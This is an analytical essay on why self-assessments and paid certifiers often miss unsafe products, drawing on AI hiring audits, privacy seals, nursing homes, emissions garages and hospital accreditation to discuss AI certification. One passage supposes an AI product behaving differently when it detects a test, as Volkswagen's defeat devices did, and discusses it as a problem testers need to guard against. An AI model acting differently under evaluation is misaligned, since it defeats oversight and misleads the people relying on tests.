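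The main statistic in the audits that employers did post is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. In the earlier and smaller sample, Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386. So employers published some unflattering results, though nobody knows how many they suppressed.

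The data were a bigger problem. The law permits made-up test data when real data are too scarce, and some audits used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so with enough fake applicants almost any tool would look fair. The law also permits pooled data, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits. Independent auditors signed these audits, but their independence was of limited use because the rules let them audit data that had little to do with the employer's own hiring.

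In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The city had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. State auditors checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints to find other violations, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible agency.

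### Testing self-reports against outside evidence

The FactSheets and New York's hiring audits show how much vendors and employers leave out. It is harder to establish whether self-assessed products are worse, and the best evidence comes from older schemes outside AI.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and tended to rely on the sites' own assessments. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared its members with about half a million other popular sites. The safety data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to sites with new email addresses, counted the resulting junk mail, and scanned downloads for spyware. Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal. This ratio is the multiplier from the certifier example,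 and when it is above 1, a seal is a reason for suspicion.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for somewhat different things from TRUSTe, whose rules mostly concerned privacy policies. But the result held when Edelman controlled for popularity and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the paper that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. This doesn't refute the finding, because a seal can improve every site that applies and still attract worse sites than average. A site with a bad reputation to overcome gains more from an easy seal.

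TRUSTe's follow-up was weak too. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none of which led TRUSTe to require any change from a member. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013, and approved a settlement (FTC, 2015).

BBBOnLine, which offered a rival seal, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy. Edelman takes this as evidence that stricter review works. It may be, but three sites are very few, and Edelman's estimates for this seal are not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate associates the seal with less trustworthy sites. The stricter review was also slow, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

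Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. Until 2018 it based the staffing rating on unverified reports from the homes covering the two weeks before an inspection, and homes that guessed the date could bring in extra staff. It then switched to daily payroll records. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* analysed more than 14,000 homes and found that seven in ten had lower staffing under the new method, with an average decrease of 12%. A quarter of homes had at least one day in three months with no registered nurse at work.

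Medicare objected to the comparison because the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently, so it would be unfair to call the whole difference dishonest. In *Winning at All Costs*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) looked for deliberate inflation of self-reported measures at 1,219 Californian homes and estimated that 6% to 8.5% of them did it, according to Chief Healthcare Executive. Many of the other homes had probably reported an untypical fortnight accurately, which is another example of the narrow-scope problem. A resident who needs help on a Sunday is little better off if the home accurately reported its best two weeks than if it lied.

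The gap between reported and actual staffing was widest at for-profit nursing homes, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, which reported on a study of 15,399 homes. Medicare grades homes against one another, so the old ratings favored some owners over others. If every home had inflated its reports equally, the ranking would have stayed the same and the inflation would have done less damage.

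For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested whether Energy Star, the federal label program for energy-efficient goods, would detect fake products. They set up four bogus firms and submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected 2 and never responded about the other 3, according to The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products*. One approved product was a gas-powered alarm clock. Real companies asked to buy two of the fake products.

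Among the 17 products that got a decision, the false-pass rate was 88%. Even if Energy Star approved every genuine product, the multiplier would be 0.88, so approval told a buyer almost nothing about whether the manufacturer's figures were true. The test did not measure how often real manufacturers invent figures, and they have more to lose than a shell company. Green Building Advisor's *The Energy Star Audit Wobble* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency, which helped run the label, pointed to its tests of products already on sale. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes how the programme began revising its certification process after the investigation.

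### When self-assessment is informative

One argument for self-assessment is that a start-up with ten employees may not be able to afford an outside audit. BBBOnLine's backlog also suggests that careful review is hard to offer to everyone. The vendor knows things that an examiner would take weeks to discover, such as which kinds of scan its engineers already distrust. Filling in a mapping can be useful even if no customer reads it, because a vendor that records its gaps honestly has a list of what to fix.

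Kuehnert and colleagues found that FactSheets worked best as the start of a conversation. One city privacy specialist said that a vendor had answered candidly, if imperfectly, because it did not expect the city to use the answers against it, and that the two then worked together to improve the system. Another vendor wrote that it handled bias through mandatory human review. That answer is nearly worthless as evidence, but it lets a buyer ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the software.

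However, one document can't easily be both candid and good advertising. A vendor will admit more to a customer in private than in a public registry that its competitors can read. It might make sense to have two documents, a frank list of gaps for the buyer or assessor and a short public list of results that outsiders can check.

The nursing-home reform suggests what those results should look like. Homes still report their own payroll data, as the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) notes. The data became more informative because homes had to report a specific quantity for every day, and because the numbers came from what Williams, Zheng and White (2019) call auditable data in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes*. A home that reports a nonexistent nurse now has to falsify wage records too. Medicare also penalized bad numbers by downgrading homes that reported seven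 or more days without a registered nurse, and about half of those homes lost overall stars, according to KFF Health News.

The brain-scan vendor could similarly report, for each version, how many bleeds its software missed that hospital doctors later confirmed. Hospitals keep those diagnoses for their own purposes, so an assessor could pick a few hospitals at random and check the vendor's figures against their records. Where no such records exist, a vendor can at least test its product on publicly available data. None of the evaluations in the 39 FactSheets used a public dataset.

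## Why would a certifier pass an unsafe product?

Hiring an outside certifier takes the final judgement away from the vendor, but the certifier has its own business to protect. It may lose the client if it refuses a certificate, and there is a good chance that nobody will find out if it passes an unsafe product. Economists have modelled this choice for credit raters, auditors and testing laboratories, and many of their results depend on whether the certifier gains more by keeping the client than it expects to lose from being caught.

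A certifier can expect to profit from passing an unsafe product when the value of keeping the client exceeds the chance of exposure times the loss from exposure. Suppose a client is worth $200,000 to a certifier, and exposure would cost it $5 million in lost business and legal bills. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected cost of a false pass is $100,000, which is less than the client is worth. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost rises to $500,000, and the certifier is better off failing the product. The break-even chance is 4%.

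A certifier can pass a very dangerous product and still be unlikely to be exposed. It is exposed only if the product causes harm, someone traces the harm to the product, and someone shows that the certifier should have caught the defect. If the chances of these steps are 40%, 25% and 20%, each given the steps before it, the chance of exposure is 2%.

The client's value matters only to the extent that a refusal would drive the client away. If three in four refused vendors would fix their products and come back, refusing costs the certifier $50,000 on average, and honesty is more profitable even at 2%. The certifier's incentive to pass an unsafe product therefore depends heavily on how easily a vendor can find another certifier.

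A certifier can also save money by not examining the product properly. In January 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, notes that observers mainly blamed the laboratory's wish to cut costs.

### When reputation keeps a certifier honest

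Strausz's model shows when a certifier's fear of losing its reputation is enough to keep it honest. In each period a seller arrives with a product whose quality only the seller knows. The certifier can examine the product for a fee, or secretly offer the top grade in return for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality when they use the product, and they never again trust a certifier that lied. The certifier therefore stays honest only if its future profits from honest certification are worth more than the largest bribe it could collect today.

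In the simplest version of Strausz's model, examinations cost nothing and the certifier gets the full value of any bribe. If a monopoly certifier charges its most profitable fee, the model's formulas imply that the largest bribe is six times its average honest profit per period. Two certifiers that split the market equally at the same fee would each earn half as much from honest work, but the largest bribe would be the same size and so equal twelve periods of profit. Honesty is therefore easier to sustain when one certifier has the whole market.

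A certifier also needs high fees to stay honest, because one with thin profits has little to lose if caught taking a bribe. Strausz finds that a certifier that cares relatively little about the future may have to charge more than the monopoly price. Fewer sellers apply when the fee is higher, so the uncertified products are better on average and sell for more. A false certificate then adds less to a bad product's price, so its seller won't pay as large a bribe.

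This argument assumes that buyers detect every false pass. If they detect only 2% of them, the loss from being exposed must be more than fifty times the bribe to deter a certifier from taking it. Buyers of AI products will often not learn whether a product was safe, so a certifier may have a good reputation only because nobody has checked its work.

The certifier's other sources of income also matter. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled credit rating agencies and found that concern for their reputation keeps them honest only if a large enough share of their income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, an agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough, because it then gains more from exploiting buyers' trust than from adding to it. If this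 carries over to AI, a firm that earns most of its income from security audits would have more reason to be careful with AI certificates than a firm that sells only AI certificates.

### Shopping for a certifier

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds the client's ability to shop around. In its model, a rating agency shows the issuer of an investment a proposed rating and collects its fee only if the issuer publishes that rating. An issuer that dislikes the rating can try another agency. Some investors understand these incentives, while others take ratings at face value.

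Bolton and colleagues find that a market with two rating agencies is often less efficient than a market with one. Two agencies could give investors more information, but issuers can choose to publish only the better rating. Agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take ratings at face value, when failures are less likely to damage the agency's reputation, and when the client brings in more business.

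Shopping for a certifier can mislead buyers even if every certifier is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) models a market in which each agency's estimate is unbiased, but issuers can choose to disclose only the most favourable one. Agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so issuers gain little by shopping. Their estimates differ more for complex assets, which makes the most favourable one more likely to be too high.

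The same thing could happen with Certifier A from the first section, which passes 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones. Suppose every vendor can try up to three certifiers of this quality and keep refusals secret, and the certifiers' errors are independent. An unsafe product then has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. Almost every safe product gets one too, so the multiplier rises from 0.22 to 0.49. If 20 of 100 products are unsafe, the unsafe share of certified products roughly doubles, from 5.3% to about 11%, although no certifier has lied or lowered its standards.

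Real certifiers use the same standard and read the same documents, so they would probably make some of the same mistakes, and the damage would be smaller. But refused vendors would learn which certifiers are lenient. Those certifiers would gain clients, and certification would become less strict on average even if no certifier changed its standards.

### A field test in New York's garages

American car emissions testing offers unusually good evidence on competition between certifiers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million computer-based tests at 11,423 licensed private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so facilities could not compete on price.

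The test fee was a small part of what a garage could earn from a customer. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such bills as gross margin. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after the researchers controlled for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since busy neighbourhoods might differ in other ways, Bennett and colleagues also looked at cases where competition should matter less:

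- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Competition had no significant effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.
- Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of their internal self-checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one. This made cheating easier on the older cars, and competition raised pass rates for them but hardly at all for the newer ones.

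New facilities, which had few regular customers, responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones.

The researchers caution that they cannot be certain the relationship is causal, because competition was not randomly assigned. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation that fits the findings on fleets, luxury cars and the rule change for 2001 models.

The measured effect of competition was small. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no facility had had a competitor within 0.2 miles. That is about 2% of the roughly two million failures in the data. It is probably an underestimate, because many drivers will travel further than 0.2 miles for a pass. But earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York, cited in the paper, estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should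 have failed. If those estimates are anywhere near right for New York's newer tests, most fraudulent passes would continue even if every garage had a local monopoly.

Supervision did not eliminate it either. In 2010 the state conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 as a result of those audits and customer complaints.

*Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows that markets with many small competing firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional reaction. An AI certifier might specialise in medical imaging, for example, and compete on expertise. Its auditors would probably feel worse about passing software that misses bleeding in the brain than about overlooking a late policy review. Certification based mostly on paperwork may therefore lack the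 protection that an emotional reaction provides.

### Honest certifiers can sell uninformative certificates

A certifier that never lies may still choose to reveal very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. Buyers assume the worst about any product without a certificate, so sellers will pay to avoid this. The certifier can collect from nearly all of them by setting a standard that nearly all of them meet. Buyers therefore learn almost nothing from a certificate about how good the product is.

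Stahl and Strausz (2017) explain in *Certification and Market Transparency* that Lizzeri's result depends on his assumptions that the certifier charges the same fee for every grade and that certification affects only who gets the money, not whether worthwhile sales take place. In their model, a certifier that can charge different fees for different grades maximises its profit by revealing everything.

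Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This need not conflict with the evidence from New York, because the garages could falsify results and Lizzeri's certifiers cannot. Competition may therefore make certificates both more detailed and more likely to be false.

Many certifiers reveal little more than a pass. Underwriters Laboratory, an American product tester, typically keeps its exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*. This may help, because *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) finds that vaguer certificates can reduce the threat of capture. That is probably because a plain pass is worth less to a bad vendor than a false top grade, so the vendor will pay less for it.

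Stahl and Strausz mainly ask whether the seller or the buyer should pay for certification, and they favour the seller. When sellers pay, those with good products apply, so buyers can be suspicious of sellers who don't. When buyers pay, they can't infer anything about a product from the fact that it wasn't examined. A certifier that sells to buyers also earns more when they are unsure about quality. In one version of the model, it sets its fee so that a buyer who sees a high product price thinks the product equally likely to be good or bad.

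This argument supports issuer-pays only when certifiers are honest and certificates are voluntary. If a law requires every vendor to have a certificate, the decision to apply no longer reveals much about the product. Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave capture out of their model, and say that switching to buyer payment makes sense only if capture is significantly worse when sellers pay. They also point out that the seller of a bad product would want to bribe the certifier whoever pays the fee. A later section compares the alternatives.

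### False passes without bad faith

A certifier that also sells advice has more to lose when a client leaves. If the $200,000 client in the first example also buys advice worth $300,000 to the certifier, the break-even chance of exposure rises from 4% to 10%. The certifier's staff can be biased without consciously thinking about the lost income, because people who helped design a vendor's controls tend to believe that the controls work.

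The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from giving such advice to clients they certify. Congress required American firms to separate auditing from consulting after the accounting firm Andersen approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. Strausz argues that this kind of separation could make capture worse, because it reduces the future income that an honest auditor stands to lose. That would be true if clients bought advice from auditors with a reputation for honesty. But if they bought it from auditors who had been easy on them, the consulting income would reward false passes, and Andersen allegedly received lucrative side contracts in this way.

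An auditor who returns to the same vendor every year knows where to look for problems, but may also accept an explanation that a new auditor would question. Auditors also pick up habits from colleagues. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that emissions inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage. Most inspectors earn an hourly wage and few take bribes, so personal gain is unlikely to explain this. An auditor who has only worked for a lenient certifier may think its pass rate is normal.

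Staff also move between certifiers and the companies they examine. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid giving it a harsh report, even if nobody there has asked for a favour. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) lists overlapping professional networks among the subtler ways an industry can capture its regulators. Hadfield and Clark were affiliated with OpenAI and Anthropic when they wrote the paper, which shows how closely AI policy and the AI industry overlap.

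Hadfield and Clark also list dependence on the industry for information. Stahl and Strausz report that Stiftung Warentest, a German organisation that tests consumer products, began buying its test items off the shelf after finding that manufacturers had manipulated the ones it ordered from them. An AI certifier can do the same with software that anyone can buy, but it usually needs the vendor's permission to see training data, internal test results and incident logs. A vendor can influence the examination by being slow to provide these, because an auditor with a deadline may settle for less evidence.

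### How AI differs from these models

Some AI certifiers will have only a few large clients. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license competing private regulators, but they concede that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing a particular type of AI. Each client would then provide a large share of its regulator's income. If the client in the first example were worth $2 million instead of $200,000, the break-even chance of exposure would be 40%.

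This matters most for developers of the most advanced models. Under several American proposals, they would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The problem should be smaller for hiring tools or office software, where a certifier that loses one vendor still has many others.

The harm from an AI product can also be slow to appear or hard to trace. A job applicant rejected by a faulty tool may never learn that the tool was involved. Hadfield and Clark ask whether courts could trace the cause of a hospital patient's bad outcome when an AI system behaved in a way that was hard to foresee. Delay weakens the deterrent even if exposure eventually comes. A certifier that discounts the future at 10% a year would treat a $5 million loss ten years away as a loss of about $1.9 million today. Even with a 10% chance of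 exposure, the expected loss would be about $193,000, slightly less than the value of a $200,000 client.

If a product changes after the examination, the certifier can blame any failure on a later update. This may be true, which makes careless certifiers harder to identify. But software, unlike a hospital or a car, can be copied exactly, so the certifier can keep the version it examined and another team can later test whether the defect was already there.

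Repeat testing also costs little for many AI products. A second team could run the brain-scan software on another 500 scans without recruiting any new patients. Hadfield and Clark suggest that private regulators could require regular automated sampling of an AI system's performance. Suppose independent testers re-examined one in ten certified products and caught 80% of the false passes among them. In the first example, this would raise the chance of exposure from 2% to almost 10%, which is enough to make honest certification more profitable than passing an unsafe product.

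Those testers would have to make sure the product behaved normally during the test. Volkswagen installed devices in its cars that could detect laboratory tests and change how the cars behaved, so data collected outside the laboratory were far more reliable, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. An AI product could also behave differently under test, and repeating the same recognisable test would not reveal it. Testers would need some cases that look like ordinary use, or records from actual customers.

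## Did hospital accreditation track patient safety?

Hospitals are a good test of how issuer-pays certification works in practice. For decades, most American hospitals have hired private bodies to inspect them, and government inspectors have re-inspected some of those hospitals to see what the private inspectors missed. Researchers can also track patient outcomes.

### How deeming works

A hospital that wants Medicare payments must meet federal health and safety requirements called *conditions of participation*, on subjects such as nursing, infection control and fire safety. It can have a state agency inspect it, or it can hire a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. If the hospital passes the accreditor's inspection, CMS generally treats it as meeting the conditions, a practice called *deeming*. CMS approves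 an accreditor for up to six years after checking that its standards and methods meet or exceed CMS's own, according to the agency's final rule on supervising accreditors, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026).

The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that now also certifies health care organisations' use of AI. It accredited 2,847 (85%) of the 3,337 privately accredited hospitals in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018). Hospitals paid it an average of about $18,000 per inspection in 2015, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *The Joint Commission*. The Journal also found that 20 of the Commission's 32 board members worked for health systems it accredited or for their parent organisations.

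So hospitals choose and pay their accreditor, and hospital executives help run it. But the Joint Commission also has a lot to lose. In Strausz's model, a dominant certifier can stay honest more easily because it has more future income at stake, provided that buyers notice its mistakes.

### Accredited and state-inspected hospitals

Lam and colleagues compared the 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. They used Medicare records of about 4.2 million admissions in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six common types of surgery. They adjusted for patients' age, sex, other illnesses and eligibility for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They also adjusted for each hospital's size, ownership, location and teaching status, and in effect compared hospitals within the same region.

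| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.6) |

The difference in medical deaths had a P value of 0.03, below the 0.05 threshold that many studies use for significance. The researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 because they were making four comparisons, and only the difference in medical readmissions met it. Patients rated accredited hospitals slightly worse, at 3.2 stars out of five against 3.4. The results for 2015 were similar.

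Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its rivals. Death rates among medical patients were 10.1% and 10.3% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance, and surgical death rates and medical readmission rates were the same to one decimal place. In one of several further checks, the Joint Commission's hospitals had lower surgical death rates. Advisory Board (2018) reported that Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, said big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to choose the Joint Commission and people expect them to have better outcomes. He found it worrying that the effect was so small.

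The study compared hospitals that hired their own inspector with hospitals inspected by the state. Patients seem to be at most slightly safer in the hospitals that hired their own. Every hospital was subject to one kind of inspection or the other, so the study can't show whether inspection itself makes patients safer. Both kinds could save many lives and the two groups could still look alike.

### The Joint Commission's objections

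The Joint Commission replied that the study had compared "two radically different groups of hospitals" (Porter, *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*). About two-thirds of the hospitals it accredited had at least 100 beds, while 93% of the state-inspected ones had fewer than 100. Large hospitals tend to treat sicker patients, and the billing records used in the study list a patient's illnesses without showing how severe they are. The surgeon Carlos Pellegrini made the same case in a column for the American College of Surgeons, *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), noting that 216 of the Joint Commission's hospitals were major teaching hospitals and that none of the state-inspected ones were.

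The researchers did adjust for size and teaching status. But only four state-inspected hospitals had 400 beds or more, which is too few to support firm conclusions about large state-inspected hospitals, even after adjustment. The study is more informative about small hospitals, since 1,216 accredited and 987 state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds. Comparing only those hospitals would address much of the objection about size.

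The missing data on severity probably made accredited hospitals look worse than they were. Their greater resources probably had the opposite effect. Of the Joint Commission's hospitals, 73% had an intensive care unit, compared with 28% of the state-inspected ones. It is hard to say which bias was larger.

The objection to the surgical results is stronger, because the finding of equal mortality is mostly about hip replacements. These made up more than 80% of the operations at state-inspected hospitals, since small hospitals rarely perform the heart, lung and artery operations in the study.

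The Joint Commission also argued that the study's figures implied 12,000 fewer deaths among patients at the hospitals it accredited. It applied the 0.4-point difference in medical deaths to about 3 million admissions. Even if accreditation caused the whole difference, the confidence interval is consistent with anywhere from about 3,000 to 24,000 fewer deaths. Pellegrini repeats the 12,000 figure but writes in the same column that the difference between the groups "eliminates any chance of valid results". If the comparison is invalid, it can't show that accreditation saved 12,000 lives.

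These objections make it harder to rule out a modest benefit from private accreditation, but they aren't evidence of one. They also weaken the comparison between accreditors less, because those hospitals were more alike. About a third of the Joint Commission's hospitals and half of its rivals' had fewer than 100 beds, and both groups included major teaching hospitals.

### Other evidence on patient outcomes

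Comparing each hospital with itself is one way to avoid comparing unlike hospitals. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined deaths among patients admitted during the weeks of surprise Joint Commission inspections. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, mortality fell for patients admitted during the inspections and then returned to its usual level.

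The most likely explanation is that staff took more care while inspectors were in the building. If so, inspection can improve care, but only temporarily, and inspectors see a hospital performing better than it normally does, even when the visit is unannounced.

Two studies from South Korea are more favourable to accreditation. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that heart attack patients were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days at accredited hospitals, even though patients there had more coexisting illnesses and more often arrived through the emergency room. Accreditation made no difference to readmissions or length of stay. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* followed hospitals that gained accreditation in 2014 and found that deaths from heart attack and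 stroke fell afterwards. The hospitals' staffing and patients had not changed much, but a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of accreditation from a general improvement in treatment.

By contrast, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, which used comparison groups to allow for such trends, found no significant overall gain in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. One measure of blood infections improved, but there were signs that more patients died in hospital after accreditation. The researchers suggested that accredited hospitals might have begun to receive sicker patients, though that explanation doesn't fit well with the rise in deaths from heart attack.

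The systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no effect, and none reported overall harm. The Joint Commission's own review, which Pellegrini cites, counted 135 positive results among 170 articles on accreditation and certification. These counts probably overstate the benefits of accreditation, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. They also give a small study the same weight as a large one.

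Some of the positive studies measure whether hospitals follow recommended procedures, not whether patients recover. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), most of whom worked for the Joint Commission, compared hospitals on 16 such measures in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*. According to Lam and colleagues, the accredited hospitals scored marginally better. They also note that the Joint Commission emphasises and assesses many measures of this kind. Hospitals that prepare for its accreditation should therefore do better on them.

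The most encouraging results come from studies that compare accredited hospitals with one another. Among 31 Danish hospitals, those with full accreditation had lower mortality and shorter patient stays than those with partial accreditation. The systematic review describes similar differences between hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards and those that did not. Better-run hospitals may do well on both accreditation and patient outcomes. But the inspectors' detailed findings seem to contain information about safety that is lost when the only published result is a pass.

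### What the accreditors missed

Death rates are an indirect test of inspectors, because many other things affect whether patients survive. CMS had a more direct test, the *look-back survey*. Within 60 days of an accreditor's inspection, a state team that had not seen the results did its own full inspection of the hospital.

CMS then compared the two sets of findings. It was interested in *condition-level deficiencies*, which are failures serious enough to limit a hospital's capacity to give adequate care or to harm patients' health and safety. If the state team found one that the accreditor had missed, and it had probably existed when the accreditor visited, that inspection counted as a miss. The *disparity rate* is the percentage of look-back surveys that revealed at least one miss. CMS gives these figures for fiscal year 2019:

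| Type of facility | Look-back surveys | Share of deemed facilities | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 3% | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 4% | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and rural) | 13 | 3% | 46% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 4% | 34% |
| Hospices | 32 | 1% | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 2% | 8% |

The accreditor had missed at least one serious problem in about two in five hospitals. With only 99 surveys, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The figures also combine all accreditors. CMS based the number of surveys for each accreditor partly on how many facilities it accredits, so the Joint Commission's rivals may have had only about 15 of the 99 hospital surveys between them. That is too few to show which accreditor is most lenient. CMS suspended look-back surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic and never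 resumed them.

GAO's *Medicare* (2004) warned that the disparity rate can also make an accreditor look better than it is. Suppose that 40 of 100 hospitals have serious deficiencies and the accreditor misses 20 of them. The disparity rate is 20%. If only 20 of the 100 have serious deficiencies the next year and the accreditor misses 16, the rate falls to 16%, even though the accreditor now misses 80% of the deficient hospitals instead of 50%. Similarly, the rate for home health agencies may be low because their accreditors are good or because state teams find little wrong with the agencies.

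GAO therefore looked separately at the hospitals with deficiencies. State teams had re-inspected 500 Joint Commission hospitals in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and found serious deficiencies in 157. The Joint Commission had missed the deficiencies in 123 of those 157 hospitals, or 78%. The disparity rate for the same sample was only 25%, because it divides the 123 by all 500 hospitals.

The multiplier from the certifier example in the first section was at best 0.78 here. Before the Joint Commission's inspection, a hospital in the sample had a 31% chance of having a serious deficiency. If the Joint Commission found none, the chance was still at least 26%. Patients could therefore learn very little from a clean inspection about whether a state team would find a serious deficiency.

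The Joint Commission objected that GAO gave it too little credit for finding problems that hospitals then fixed before the state team arrived. This is a good objection, because the sample would show those hospitals as having no deficiencies. If there were 100 of them, the Joint Commission would have missed 123 of 257 bad hospitals, or 48%. State teams also checked about 22 conditions per hospital, or 11,000 in total, and found deficiencies in only 2% of them. Any two inspectors will sometimes disagree, so a fair benchmark would be how often two state teams reach different conclusions about the same hospital.

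Accreditors missed many deficiencies, yet patients in accredited hospitals died no more often than patients in state-inspected hospitals. Part of the explanation may be that many deficiencies have little effect on 30-day mortality. For example, a hospital with blocked fire exits can have a very low death rate for years if there is no fire. Or the better-funded accredited hospitals may have had other strengths that made up for weaker inspection. If the first explanation is right, mortality studies will miss some of the dangers that inspection is supposed to prevent, and a low death rate is not enough to show that an accreditor does its job.

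### The 2026 rule

In 2004 CMS could not put the Joint Commission's hospital programme on probation, because a federal statute gave the programme a special status. CMS had also cut look-back surveys from 5% of the Joint Commission's hospitals to about 1%. CMS now has more power over accreditors, and the rule it published on 16 June 2026 adds to that power from 16 June 2027.

A 2017 Wall Street Journal article had reported on three accredited hospitals with serious safety problems. CMS expelled two of them from Medicare, but all three kept their accreditation and could still advertise it. Their accreditor also sold consulting services. Under the new rule, CMS will no longer recognise the accreditation of a hospital it has expelled. Expulsion is rare, however, and CMS expelled 58 accredited facilities of all kinds between January 2015 and September 2023.

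Four of the nine approved accreditors sell advice to the facilities they inspect. The rule restricts paid services such as mock inspections, in which consultants look for problems for a hospital to fix before the real inspection. An accreditor may not sell these services to a hospital before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a repeat inspection, or in response to a complaint the accreditor has received about the hospital. Hospitals can still buy advice from anyone else at any time. Some accreditors argued that internal firewalls already kept their consultants and inspectors apart. CMS replied that a conflict of interest could still affect the final accreditation decision.

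That reasoning would justify a complete ban, but an accreditor may still sell advice for the first two years of each three-year cycle. The restriction stops it from coaching a hospital just before the test. It does less to reduce the accreditor's financial interest in the hospital, because a client that spends $300,000 on advice is equally valuable whether it pays in the first year or the third. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 bans advice throughout the cycle.

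Inspections already had to be unannounced, but some accreditors gave up to an hour's notice or let hospitals choose dates to avoid. An hour is long enough to call in extra nurses or clear a corridor. Other accreditors came in the same month every cycle, or revealed the visit by calling about payment shortly beforehand. The rule bans advance notice and requires unpredictable timing. Hospitals objected that impostors had posed as inspectors, and CMS answered that staff can check credentials at the door.

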